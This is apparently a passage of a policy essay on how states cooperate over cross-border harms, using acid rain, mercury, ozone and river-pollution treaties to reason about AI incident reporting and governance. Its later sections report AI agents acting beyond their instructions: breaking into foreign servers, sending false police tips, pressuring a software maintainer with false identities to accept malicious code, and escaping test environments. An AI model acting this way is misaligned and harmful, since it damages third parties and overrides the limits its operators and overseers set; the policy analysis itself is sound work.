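The maximum works this well only because a single state gains enough to cover the full cost. If the best effort gave each state 3 instead of 30, no state would act alone, but four states could split the cost at 2.5 each and all gain.

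Arce and Sandler argue that it is rare for only the lowest effort or only the highest to count. More often the lowest effort matters most but the others also count, which they call a *weaker-link* good. Their examples include protection against computer viruses on a network. In one of their games, two players can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units, and each unit lowers the contributor's payoff by 2. Both would gain 4 overall if each contributed 2 units. In a version where extra protection quickly loses value, that outcome is unstable, and the game settles with one player contributing one unit and gaining 1, while the other contributes nothing and gains 3. So even when protection depends mostly on the lowest effort, someone may still be tempted to leave the work to others.

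Barrett's 2007 book sorts international problems into five types, three of which match the formulas. *Single best effort* corresponds to the maximum, as when one country builds a missile that can deflect an asteroid. *Weakest link* corresponds to the minimum, as with polio, because the world can't be rid of it while one country still has it. *Aggregate effort* corresponds to the sum, as in slowing climate change. In *mutual restraint*, states agree not to do something, such as test nuclear weapons. In *coordination*, states choose the same standard so that their systems fit together, and no state gains by choosing a different one.

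Anomaly mainly objects that Barrett extends this framework to cases where people disagree about what is good. A ban on cloning for medical research benefits everyone only if everyone wants it. The objection also applies to AI, because a limit that one government sees as protection may look to another like an attempt to hold its country back.

### Why states coordinate more easily

Barrett concluded in a 2016 paper that states struggle to enforce agreements to cooperate but find it relatively easy to coordinate. Smallpox eradication was a coordination problem. A country that eliminated the disease at home still had to guard against new cases from abroad, so elimination might not be worth the cost. But once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one to do so would complete its eradication and spare everyone the expense and risk of vaccination. Each government therefore wanted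 to eliminate the disease as long as the others did. States in that position need reassurance that others will act more than they need the threat of punishment.

Fear of a catastrophe can have the same effect, as Barrett (2013) shows with a model of climate change in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. Each country gains *bQ* from the world's total cut in emissions, *Q*, and pays *cq*²/2 for its own cut, *q*. Here *b* is the benefit per unit, and *c* sets how fast costs rise. If the total falls short of a threshold, every country also loses a large amount, *X*. Without *X*, the countries face the familiar dilemma. If *X* is large and everyone knows the threshold, a country that cuts slightly less than its share makes every country, including itself, lose *X*. It therefore has no reason to cheat, and a treaty only has to settle how much each country cuts.

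The result depends on countries knowing where the threshold is. If they are unsure, cutting a little less raises the chance of disaster only slightly, so they again have an incentive to hold back. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be does not have this effect.

Barrett tests his reasoning against an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Groups of six students received €40 each and played ten rounds. In each round, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot without talking to the others. If the pot reached €120, they kept what they had left. If it didn't, each had a 90 percent chance of losing it all. Paying €2 every round would leave everyone with €20, while paying nothing would leave an expected €4. Only five of the ten groups reached the target, which Barrett attributes to the players' inability to communicate. If they could have made a treaty, he argues, a player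 who left it would have gained nothing, because the other five would have cut their payments to €84 in total. The player who left would then have had to pay €36 or face the gamble, and either choice was worth €4 instead of €20.

Later experiments support this theoretical distinction, though they are laboratory games with small stakes. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that a known threshold made collective action "virtually assured", while an uncertain one brought the dilemma back. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour changed sharply once the uncertainty passed a certain size.

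### Sorting AI safeguards

Barrett's types predate today's AI systems, and applying them takes some judgement. A developer's fix to its own model looks like a single best effort. If a company corrects a model that gives wrong drug doses, every hospital that uses the version on the company's servers gets the correction. The company has its own reason to act because it wants to keep its customers. Openly available models fit this type less well, because people run their own copies and each must install the update. Protection then depends on the slowest users, which is closer to a weaker link. Research that makes AI safer in general is different because it also benefits competitors. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that it may be underfunded for this reason and discusses a joint international project to pay for it.

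Protecting a model's weights from theft is a weakest-link problem when several companies hold equally capable models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief would need them to run a copy. If companies in five countries hold equally capable models, a thief will target the least secure company, and the other four will have spent money on security without keeping that capability from the thief. But models are often unequal. When one company is well ahead, poor security at other companies can't expose its model. Its security also protects its own investment, so its situation resembles that of state A when the safeguard saves A 12. And a government that hopes to steal a rival's model has no interest in helping the rival guard it.

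Limits on a race between AI developers depend on mutual restraint and are by far the hardest of these safeguards to agree on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes institutions that favour stronger safeguards but fear losing an advantage to faster competitors. This is the ten-state dilemma with an added penalty for whoever slows down alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a promise isn't enough, because a company cannot credibly commit to safety standards without outside enforcement.

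Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. This matches Anomaly's point that substitutes were available for the chemicals restricted by the ozone treaty. Compliance is also harder to check for cyber weapons than for conventional ones, because a state that reveals its cyber weapons makes them largely useless, while an inspector can count shells without making them less useful.

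A treaty could hold if every government believed that AI above some level of capability would be a disaster for all, including whoever built it. Restraint would then be a coordination problem, and the race would no longer belong in the hardest category. But nobody knows where that level lies, or whether there is a single one, and Barrett's climate model implies that agreeing the danger is enormous would not make up for this uncertainty.

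A shared format for reporting AI incidents is the clearest case of coordination. Suppose two states, A and B, each want their own format to become the common one. A gets 5 and B gets 3 if both use A's, the reverse holds if both use B's, and neither gets anything if they differ. They may argue for years over which format to choose, but once they have chosen, neither wants to switch. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) lists rival standards as one sign that states are forming competing technology blocs.

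It is also much easier to agree on what incident reports should contain than to get governments and companies to file them. Reporting its own failure embarrasses a government or company, while most of the benefit goes to others. Voluntary guidelines already listed the information to share about nuclear accidents, but after 1986 states made reporting them a binding duty. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Schwab, Gomez and colleagues, proposes thresholds for identifying AI incidents that need a response across borders. Governments could use such thresholds to decide when to raise the alarm, but the thresholds alone would not give a reluctant government a reason to do so.

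### Four reasons for international AI rules

In the discussion so far, states need one another because one state's conduct damages another. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) assesses nine policy areas by four factors that give states a reason to make rules together: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability. The last three can apply without a spillover between states.

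*Regulatory arbitrage* means moving an activity to a country with weaker rules, and it can deter states from regulating even a purely local harm. Suppose two states each host companies that test driverless cars on public roads. In each state, the tests do 12 in damage to local people, a safety rule would prevent all of it at a cost of 10, and the companies bring in 15 in wages and taxes. If both states adopt the rule, the companies stay and each state is 2 better off than if neither had it. If only one adopts it, its companies move next door. That state avoids the 12 in damage but loses the 15, leaving it 3 worse off, while its neighbour gains the 15 and suffers another 12 in damage, leaving it 3 better off. Each state therefore does better without the rule, whatever the other does. This is a prisoners' dilemma, even though every accident happens in the country where the car is tested.

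If defenders of the containment claim counted the loss of companies to a neighbour as a cross-border effect, they would have to say the same of almost any domestic rule that costs businesses money, and the claim would have almost no contained harms left to describe. The International Law Commission excluded economic effects of this sort from its articles on transboundary harm.

It is less certain how often AI companies move to escape rules. United Nations University warns of a "regulatory race to the bottom", while Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, see a trade-off. Governments that regulate separately invite arbitrage and leave companies with conflicting rules. They expect some states with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, but think the stakes are high enough to push others towards regulating alone. Arbitrage is less of a threat where the harm comes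 from using a product, because a state can apply its rules to anyone who sells there, wherever they are based.

*Uneven governance capacity* means that some states are less able to govern AI than others. A small health ministry may have no one who can test a diagnostic system, even if all the patients at risk live in that country. Shared evaluations or foreign help would protect those patients, who need it whether or not other countries are affected. Sometimes weak capacity also puts other countries at risk. The Centre for Future Generations, which took part in the study, links uneven capacity to systemic vulnerabilities, and a country that cannot police its networks may become the base for attacks on others.

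*Interoperability* means that systems and rules in different countries work together. If two regulators require the same safety test in different forms, a company must run it twice, and neither regulator can easily use the other's findings. States benefit from a common form of the test even if the product never harms anyone abroad.

Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits from international rules in five areas: oversight of companies that provide computing power, ways of tracing where content came from, model evaluations, incident monitoring, and risk management protocols. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, the distribution of chips, and bias. Bias gets this lower rating even though one biased model can cause the same harm in many countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, agreed by scientists from several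 countries, lists similar areas where competing nations share an interest, including evaluations, risk-management standards and certain ways of verifying what others do.

This weakens the containment claim, because a state may have good reasons to seek international rules against a harm that never leaves its territory. However, the framework identifies where common rules would be useful, not where states have adopted them. The three factors that need no spillover also don't all call for a treaty. States can share a reporting format through a voluntary standard, since none gains by departing from it, and a rich state can lend experts to a poor one without a convention. Arbitrage is different, because each state gains by undercutting the others and a voluntary rule would leave that incentive in place. But even easy agreements can become binding law. Arce and Sandler point out that states have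 built conventions for shipping, telecommunications and aviation around their common interest in shared standards.

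## Must cross-border damage be measured before states agree to limit it?

In the two-state bargain, both sides knew how much damage A's activity did in B. Governments seldom agree on a figure at the start, and a source state may deny that it harms anyone abroad. The dispute over acid rain began this way and took ten years of measurement to settle.

### How acid rain became a shared problem

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote a newspaper article about "insidious chemical warfare" among the nations of Europe. Rain and surface water had become much more acidic over the previous decade. Odén blamed sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from burning coal and oil, and argued that much of it blew in from other countries. According to Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues (2019), in *Acid rain and air pollution*, Sweden raised the matter at the OECD within weeks, but members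 of the OECD's air pollution committee thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. The committee agreed that acid rain might be worth looking into after the Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, reminded members that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had drifted between continents.

Odén had data that other scientists had collected for a different purpose. In 1947 Hans Egnér had set up a network of Swedish stations to measure how much the atmosphere fertilised crops, and it grew into a European network in 1954. Earlier researchers had noticed the damage but got no response. In 1927 the Norwegian professor Knut Dahl suggested that acid water was killing fish, but he had no such network to show where the acid came from.

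In a case study for the 1972 UN environment conference in Stockholm, Sweden made the first estimate of how much of its sulphur came from abroad and warned that half of Swedish lakes and rivers would reach a critical acidity within fifty years if emissions kept growing. Meanwhile, eleven countries joined an OECD project that listed emissions, measured sulphur in air and rain, and modelled how it travelled. The project's 1977 report concluded that sulphur compounds "do travel long distances in the atmosphere" and measurably affect the air in every European country. It also showed that a country could do very little about acid rain through national measures alone. NILU, the Norwegian institute that compiled the report, recalls in *Long-range transport of air pollutants* that the idea of long-range transport had been contentious and that researchers who put it forward had to prove it.

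A permanent monitoring programme, EMEP, began in 1977 under the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, and on 13 November 1979 states adopted the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. The convention set no numerical targets. According to EBSCO's *Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)*, members agreed to share research, reduce pollution gradually, hold talks between the heaviest polluters and the worst affected, and fully carry out EMEP's work.

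The order of events suggests that measurement led to the treaty, and UNECE, the commission that hosts the treaty, says a good understanding of the harmful effects is a prerequisite for agreement. But UNECE also hosts the monitoring, so it may have an interest in crediting it. There was also a political cause. IVL, the Swedish Environmental Research Institute, reports that a Soviet initiative and strong Norwegian engagement opened the negotiations. Air pollution was one of the few subjects on which East and West could work together during the Cold War. The measurements gave diplomats a credible basis for negotiating, but they don't explain why the Soviet Union wanted to negotiate.

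In 1984 members agreed to finance EMEP, and in 1985 they signed the undemanding Helsinki Protocol, which set a flat 30 percent cut in sulphur. Germany's change of position was driven more by damage to its own forests than by damage to Scandinavian lakes. In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was changing forest soils, and newspapers published many pictures of dying forests. Grennfelt and colleagues write that the alarms were often exaggerated and that scientists struggled to show that acid deposition was the only cause. Germany nevertheless acted almost immediately. Its government responded faster to uncertain damage at home than it had to well-documented damage in Scandinavia, as the two-state example would predict.

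The Oslo Protocol of 1994 set different ceilings for different countries, which required far more scientific work. Negotiators started from *critical loads*, estimates of how much pollution an ecosystem can absorb without significant harm. From 1988 each member had to map its own critical loads. An international research institute in Austria then used a computer model to find the cheapest set of national cuts that would bring pollution closer to those limits.

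### Who pollutes whom

To calculate such cuts, the model needed information on where each country's sulphur landed. The OECD project had arranged this information in what participants called "blame matrices", usually known as *source-receptor matrices*. Here is an invented one for three countries, in units of sulphur per year.

| Released in | Falls in A | Falls in B | Falls in C | Falls at sea | Total released |
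|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 6 | 30 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| Total received | 57 | 53 | 40 | 30 | 180 |

Each row shows where one country's sulphur goes, and each column shows where the sulphur that lands in one country came from. C receives 40 units, of which only 8 are its own. If it closed every power station and factory, it would still receive 32. C therefore needs an agreement, and it can see from the table that it should approach A, which sends it 20 units, and B, which sends it 12. A has less need of an agreement, since 50 of the 57 units it receives are its own.

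The three states can also use the matrix to compare plans. Suppose they want to reduce the sulphur that falls in C by 12 units, and that removing one unit costs 1 in A, 2 in B and 4 in C. They could do this with a 30 percent cut everywhere. A would spend 30 to remove 30 units, B 36 to remove 18, and C 24 to remove 6, for a total of 90. But a fifth of A's sulphur lands in C, so A could achieve the same reduction there alone by removing 60 units, at a cost of 60. B and C would save 60 between them, while A would spend 30 more. If B and C gave A 40, all three could come out ahead financially, though slightly more sulphur would fall in B than under the flat cut. Nobody could propose this plan without knowing how much of A's sulphur lands in C.

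A also has an incentive to dispute the matrix, because the figures are partly estimates. Measuring sulphur where it lands doesn't show which country it came from, so scientists calculate its path from emissions and weather and check the results against measurements. *A chronology of global air quality* notes that the measurements had to continue for many years because the weather varies so much from year to year. EMEP was a joint programme, which made it harder for a government to dismiss its results as a rival's propaganda.

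Even so, states had a matrix in 1977 but chose a flat percentage in 1985. They needed a matrix to set a different limit for each country, but not to set a binding limit. Measurement didn't guarantee compliance either. Several Eastern European states signed the 1985 protocol, but their emissions fell substantially only when their industries collapsed around 1990. In *1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, a review of the treaty's first 35 years, Byrne still found significant problems with participation and implementation.

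### Mercury

The history of mercury seems to offer another test of this question. In May 1956 a hospital in Minamata, a town in southern Japan, reported patients who had trouble walking, speaking and seeing. Chisso's chemical factory was discharging methylmercury into the bay, and residents were eating the fish. University researchers identified mercury as the cause in 1959, but the government did not officially blame the factory until 1968. Japan passed a package of pollution laws in 1970 and a compensation law in 1973. States adopted the Minamata Convention on Mercury only in October 2013, 57 years after the first report, whereas the acid rain treaty came 12 years after Odén's article.

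Evidence that mercury travels long distances came late, in the 1990s, when scientists documented high levels in Arctic people and animals far from any factory. In 2002 the UN Environment Programme published a global assessment of how mercury circulates in the atmosphere and comes down in other countries. The next year, governments on the Programme's council agreed that the evidence justified international action. The preamble to the global mercury treaty, adopted in 2013, gives long-range transport as a reason for treating mercury as a global concern. States in the acid rain convention, which already had a shared monitoring programme, had adopted a protocol on mercury and other heavy metals in 1998.

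However, the two periods are hard to compare because the treaty mainly addresses a different harm. At Minamata, mercury from a pipe poisoned people around a Japanese bay, and better measurement of the atmosphere would not have made that a foreign government's problem. The treaty deals largely with coal burning, small-scale gold mining and products that contain mercury. A fairer count would start when scientists first suspected that emissions from these sources were crossing oceans, which shortens the delay by decades.

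Politics accounts for part of the remaining delay. The United States accepted the case for action on mercury in 2003 but preferred voluntary partnerships to a treaty. In February 2009 a new administration dropped its opposition to a treaty, and governments agreed to negotiate. No new measurement explains this change. Compliance had also become cheaper, because mercury-free batteries, thermometers and chlorine plants were widely available by then. And in 1956 there was no UN environmental body to host the talks. States created one in 1972.

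The treaty is named after the Minamata disaster, and its preamble refers to the disaster's lessons. The disaster therefore counts a little against the claim that contained harms lead only to national law, although it was not enough to produce a treaty until states had evidence of harm that crossed borders.

### Ozone

States agreed to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, before scientists published the discovery of a hole in it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. States adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985. British scientists reported a steep loss of ozone over Antarctica that May.

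States may not always need to measure cross-border damage before they agree to limit it. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, although scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The research flights that produced the strongest evidence were still under way over Antarctica when states signed. The Vienna Convention and the 1979 acid rain treaty both commit states to research and cooperation without a timetable for cuts, so they fit the view that states will cooperate on research before they have measured the damage but need the measurements before they accept limits.

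States had a credible chemical explanation of how CFCs could destroy ozone. CFCs last for decades and mix throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne does the same damage wherever it is released. States therefore didn't need a matrix linking each country's emissions to ozone loss over other countries. The Montreal Protocol limits production and consumption, which governments can count. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports.

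States therefore do not need to measure damage before they agree to a treaty, or even to binding limits. Measurement helps most when a source state denies that its activity reaches other countries, or when the damage depends so much on location that equal cuts would be wasteful. Otherwise, states can limit the activity itself, provided they can count it and broadly agree on how it causes harm.

### Tracing an AI harm to its source

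To hold a source state responsible for an AI harm, a victim state must show that harm occurred, which system caused it, where someone ran that system, and how much damage it did. In the invented case of the agent that broke into a foreign website to collect prices, the website's owner may discover the altered records by comparing the database with a backup. The server's log shows the intruder's internet address, which may belong to a cloud company that knows which customer rented the machine. The customer knows what it told the agent to do. If the developer hosts the model, it may have a record of the model's reasoning and every tool the agent used. Four organisations in four countries could hold these records, and the victim has only the backup and the server log.

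In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that AI companies can see what their agents did, but only the affected organisation can see the effects. By this account, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI told Australia about its agent's intrusion 84 days after it happened. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, so after a slightly longer delay the victim might have had no logs left to check. A security vendor benefits from such warnings, but comparing these delays with the 90-day limit is fair if the figures are right.

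A victim may not notice an AI agent because it often does nothing that looks like an attack. A false tip it sends to the police resembles those people send every day. An agent that logs in with an employee's valid password looks like that employee, and files it copies remain where they were. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, but had no obvious way of knowing that an AI was behind the request. The Institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs and no resulting harm. It had deliberately left internet access open and switched off some safeguards, so these figures do not give a failure rate for ordinary products.

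Investigators can't always work out what happened by running the agent again. Participants at a May 2026 workshop held by the US standards agency NIST warned that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Asking the agent to explain its conduct doesn't help much either, since its account may be wrong.

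Acid rain was easier to measure than a computer intrusion. A station in Norway could collect foreign sulphur without the polluter's permission, whereas the best evidence of an intrusion is often on the computers of the company responsible. Sulphur also kept arriving, so a station that missed a week could collect more the next, but an intrusion may happen only once.

### Two definitions of an AI incident

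Researchers can't count AI incidents until they agree on what one is. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the OECD's definitions. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't is an *AI hazard*.

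On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published a narrower definition for the most capable agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of voluntary practices. The agencies were NIST, which sets standards, the National Security Agency, and CISA, which protects civilian networks. A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator set for the task or for human oversight, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The definition excludes actions that the operator or an attacker directed, so it does not cover an agent that follows instructions someone hid in a web page.

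| Event | OECD incident? | US control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical software underdoses patients | Yes | No, because no agent exceeded its limits |
| A price-collecting agent breaks into a foreign server and overwrites records | Yes | Yes |
| An agent escapes its test environment but harms nobody | No, though it may be a hazard | Yes |
| A hacker orders an agent to shut down a power station | Yes | No |

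Counts made under the two definitions would therefore not be comparable. A year with many escapes in testing and few injuries would produce a high count under the American definition and a low one under the OECD's. The OECD definition is better suited to studying cross-border harm, because a spillover requires damage. The American definition could give earlier warning, since it includes failures that hurt nobody, and a separate category of near-misses covers events that almost became control incidents.

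A reader could not tell from either which harms crossed a border. The OECD form has 29 fields, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, details of the person reporting, the AI system's connection to the incident, the severity and the type of harm. The country where the incident occurred is optional, as are the date, the system's name, its developer and the amount of harm. The form has no field for the country from which someone ran the system. If an agent run from the United States damages a server in Australia, the person reporting it can select either country or both. A reader could not tell which country was the source and which was the victim, so nobody could build a source-receptor matrix from such reports.

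Adding fields to incident reports for the country from which the operator ran the agent and the country where the damage occurred would fix much of this. Governments would still have to agree on what counts as the source when a German firm uses an American model on a server in Ireland. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for deciding when an incident should go beyond national authorities, and proposed a common framework. Such a framework will be hard to apply while reports leave out where the harm came from.

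### What a shared measuring body could observe

EMEP combined emissions data from governments with measurements that did not depend on the polluter. A similar body for AI would have plenty of company data if companies cooperated. The US practices advise companies to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they also recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with the victim's investigators. With logs from the company and the victim, the body could match what an agent did with what happened to the foreign server. It could also run the same tests on every model it had access to and compare how often agents exceed their instructions.

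Independent measurements would be harder to get. The OECD's monitor finds incidents in news reports, so it misses those the press doesn't cover. A shared body might set up decoy servers in many countries and record break-ins. The US practices already recommend that companies use decoys internally to catch escaped agents. International decoys would show how often intrusions occur, but in most cases they probably wouldn't show which model was responsible.

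Without help from a government or company, the body could not observe private tests or what people do with openly available models on their own computers. It could not count harms that victims have not noticed, and it could not compel anyone to hand over logs. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes such powers for a US agency. Companies would have to report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could examine the model and documents to find the cause. An international body would need states to grant it similar access, and they may refuse for the same reasons they keep their cyber weapons secret.

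The ozone treaties suggest that states could begin to limit harm without a full record of damage. For example, they could count the tests in which companies give highly capable agents access to the open internet, and agree on safeguards for those tests. The tests are easier to define than the harm they might cause, but companies would have to report them honestly, and a software test is much easier to hide than a CFC factory.

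It would be especially hard for outsiders to establish whether anyone instructed the agent. Under the American definition, a break-in is an ordinary attack if someone did and a control incident if no one did, but the two can look identical to the victim. Only the operator's records can show which it was. A government that had ordered an attack could claim that the agent had acted on its own, and it might control the only logs that could disprove this.

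## How do source states and victim states bargain?

Even when two governments agree about who harms whom, they may want different rules. A government's demands depend on how much it suffers from the harm and how much it would have to spend to reduce it. Its success also depends on what it can offer or threaten.

### Pushers and draggers

In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994), the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed a simple model of what governments ask for. They rate each state as high or low on how vulnerable its own environment is and on how much it would have to spend on cutting its pollution, relative to the size of its economy. This gives four kinds of state.

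| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of cutting pollution** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High cost of cutting pollution** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pusher states demand strict international rules, and dragger states resist them. Bystanders could comply cheaply but have little reason to care, while intermediates want the problem solved but would find their share of the solution expensive. These positions can change. A cheaper technology, for example, turns intermediates into pushers and draggers into bystanders.

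*National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) tests the model on the ozone and acid rain negotiations. For ozone, it uses skin cancer rates to estimate vulnerability to ultraviolet radiation. It reports that most of the ozone predictions came true, but West Germany and the United States fitted badly. By these measures West Germany was a dragger and the United States an intermediate, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the talks. Cheaper substitutes for the harmful chemicals may explain part of this. The paper also found that states whose companies had cleaner technology to sell favoured stricter rules, a motive that neither side of the table covers.

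The model did worse on acid rain. It explained the pushers well, but most other states did little about sulphur, whichever group they were in. The data were also weaker, because states' vulnerability in 1985 had to be judged from maps made in 1991.

West Germany's change of position over its damaged forests again fits the model poorly. According to Sprinz and Wahl's *Reversing Course* (1998), the country had resisted controls in the 1970s partly because it doubted the link between emissions and damage. Its government then came to believe the forests were in danger, though they hadn't become more sensitive to acid. By 2002 Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accepted that perceived vulnerability matters as well as actual vulnerability. This makes the model more realistic but harder to refute, because a researcher may be tempted to infer what a government perceived from the position it took.

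Ian Rowlands later tested the model on climate change and found that 11 of 24 countries behaved as it predicted. There were three possible responses, so random guesses would have been right about eight times. Interviews in five industrialised countries suggested that the model missed partly because political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pressed for cuts regardless of the scientific evidence or the cost. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta claim only that their model gives a first estimate of where states will stand, and the climate result supports no more than that.

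The model also leaves out who causes the damage. A state at the mouth of a river may suffer badly from salt discharged by a mine upstream, yet have almost no salt discharges of its own to cut. The table correctly classes that state as a pusher but doesn't show how it could get the upstream state to agree.

### Payment or coercion

When two states harm each other, each can threaten to resume polluting if the other breaks the agreement. A state downstream of a polluter cannot make this threat, because its own pollution does not flow back upstream. In *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, Mitchell and Keilbach (2001) argue that mutual harm therefore tends to produce narrow agreements, in which each side limits its pollution as long as the other does. When the harm runs one way, the victim has to bring another issue that the source state cares about into the negotiation, which they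 call linkage. They expect a victim that is stronger than the source state to use sanctions, and a weaker one to pay.

In the earlier two-state bargain, state A lost 6 by adopting a safeguard that saved state B 12, so B paid A to adopt it. B could instead threaten a trade sanction that would cost A 8. A would then lose less by adopting the safeguard than by refusing, and B would keep the full 12. But if A refuses anyway, B must either impose the sanction at its own expense or back down. A large economy can usually bear that expense, but a small one that depends on trade with A may hurt itself more than it hurts A.

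Three disputes show how differently one-way harm can end.

**The source state pays.** Sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border, drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State and damaged crops and timber. In 1931, a joint commission of the two countries recommended compensation for damaged property but none for the taxes, trade or professional income that people said they had lost, according to the United Nations summary of its report. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932 and to let a three-member tribunal decide the rest.

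In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States a further $78,000 for 1932 to 1937, according to InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental law. The arbitrators thought the evidence too poor to decide how the smelter should operate in future, so the two governments gave them until the end of 1940 to study the question. Their 1941 decision required Canada to control the fumes. The precedent is weaker than *Trail Smelter Arbitration*, an encyclopedia entry, makes it sound. The entry calls the case the first to recognise a state's liability for such damage even where no treaty had created a duty to prevent it. But Canada had accepted international responsibility in the 1935 convention, as the arbitrators noted in their 1938 decision, reprinted in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (2006). They never had to deal with a source state that refused to take part.

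**The victims share the cost.** For decades, potash mines in Alsace, in eastern France, dumped waste salt into the Rhine. *The Chlorides Convention*, by the international commission that protects the river (ICPR), reports more than 400 milligrams of chloride per litre at the German-Dutch border, a serious problem for drinking water and farming. In the 1976 *Convention on the Protection of the Rhine against Pollution by Chlorides*, France agreed to cut discharges by 60 kilograms of chloride a second. It would start by injecting 20 kilograms a second into the ground beneath Alsace, and this first stage was to cost 132 million French francs.

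| State | Share of the cost | Amount in millions of francs |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 34% | 44.9 |
| Germany | 30% | 39.6 |
| France | 30% | 39.6 |
| Switzerland | 6% | 7.9 |

The Netherlands, furthest downstream, paid the most, and the state where the salt came from paid less than a third. Switzerland also paid a share, but it is upstream of the mines, so it wasn't a victim in any simple sense.

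Even with 70 percent of the cost covered, France took more than seven years to ratify. People in Alsace feared that the injected salt would reach their groundwater. When the French government withdrew the treaty from parliament in 1979, the Netherlands recalled its ambassador. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the protection of the Rhine against pollution by chlorides* (1976) shows that the other four members had ratified by the end of 1978, that France ratified only in February 1984, and that the treaty took effect in July 1985. The first reduction began in 1987. The next year, ministers from the Rhine states rejected the second stage as too expensive for what it would achieve.

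A 1991 protocol replaced it with a cheaper plan. France would store salt on land only when the concentration at the Dutch border rose above 200 milligrams per litre, and the four states would split the cost as before. France later wanted to charge the actual cost of storage, while the Netherlands insisted on a fixed rate of 61.5 francs per ton. In the *Case Concerning the Auditing of Accounts* (2004), arbitrators at the Permanent Court of Arbitration agreed with the Netherlands that the fixed rate applied. They also found that the polluter-pays principle was not part of general international law. A victim state that pays a source state therefore has to worry about both the price and whether the work gets done.

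A source state can refuse to sign, as Britain did with the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on cutting sulphur emissions. Britain was one of Western Europe's two largest producers of sulphur dioxide, and its officials did not consider acidification a serious problem at home, according to *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* (1983). According to notes to the 1994 study by Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, Britain also objected to 1980 as the starting year for the cut, because it could easily have met the target if the starting year had been in the early 1970s. The Department of the Environment was willing to sign, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it, and Norway and Sweden could not make her change her mind. In 1988, Britain accepted limits on its large power stations under a European Community directive. Community membership gave Britain many other benefits, and its partners there had more influence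 over it than the members of the acid rain treaty did.

Mitchell and Keilbach's account fits the first two disputes. The United States was stronger than Canada and received compensation, while the Netherlands was weaker than France and paid. The account fits Britain less well, because the Nordic states were weaker but paid Britain nothing. This may be because the Trail dispute concerned one factory and the Rhine treaty mainly one group of mines, whereas Britain would have had to change how it generated electricity. Canada also had its own reason to accept a rule against cross-border fumes, since industrial smoke from Detroit blew into Ontario.

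The Trail convention covered a single factory, and France never carried out the second stage of the Rhine treaty. Anyone counting treaties would still record both as support for the spillover claim.

### What states exposed to AI can use

American and Chinese companies develop nearly all of the most capable AI models. Most other states have no comparable developer and are mainly exposed to what these systems do. When an American company's AI agent breaks into an Australian server, Australia is in much the same position as the Netherlands was, downstream on the Rhine. Australia cannot credibly threaten to let its own agents do the same, so it has to link the intrusion to another issue.

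One way a victim state might bargain is through *market access*, its power to set conditions on foreign firms that want to sell or operate there. Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI company 40 a year, and the company earns 30 a year in state B. If B alone requires the safeguard, the company is better off leaving. If state C, where it earns 25 a year, also requires it, the company would lose 55 by leaving both markets and is better off complying. Small states therefore gain a lot by acting together, and the European Union can set one condition for its whole market.

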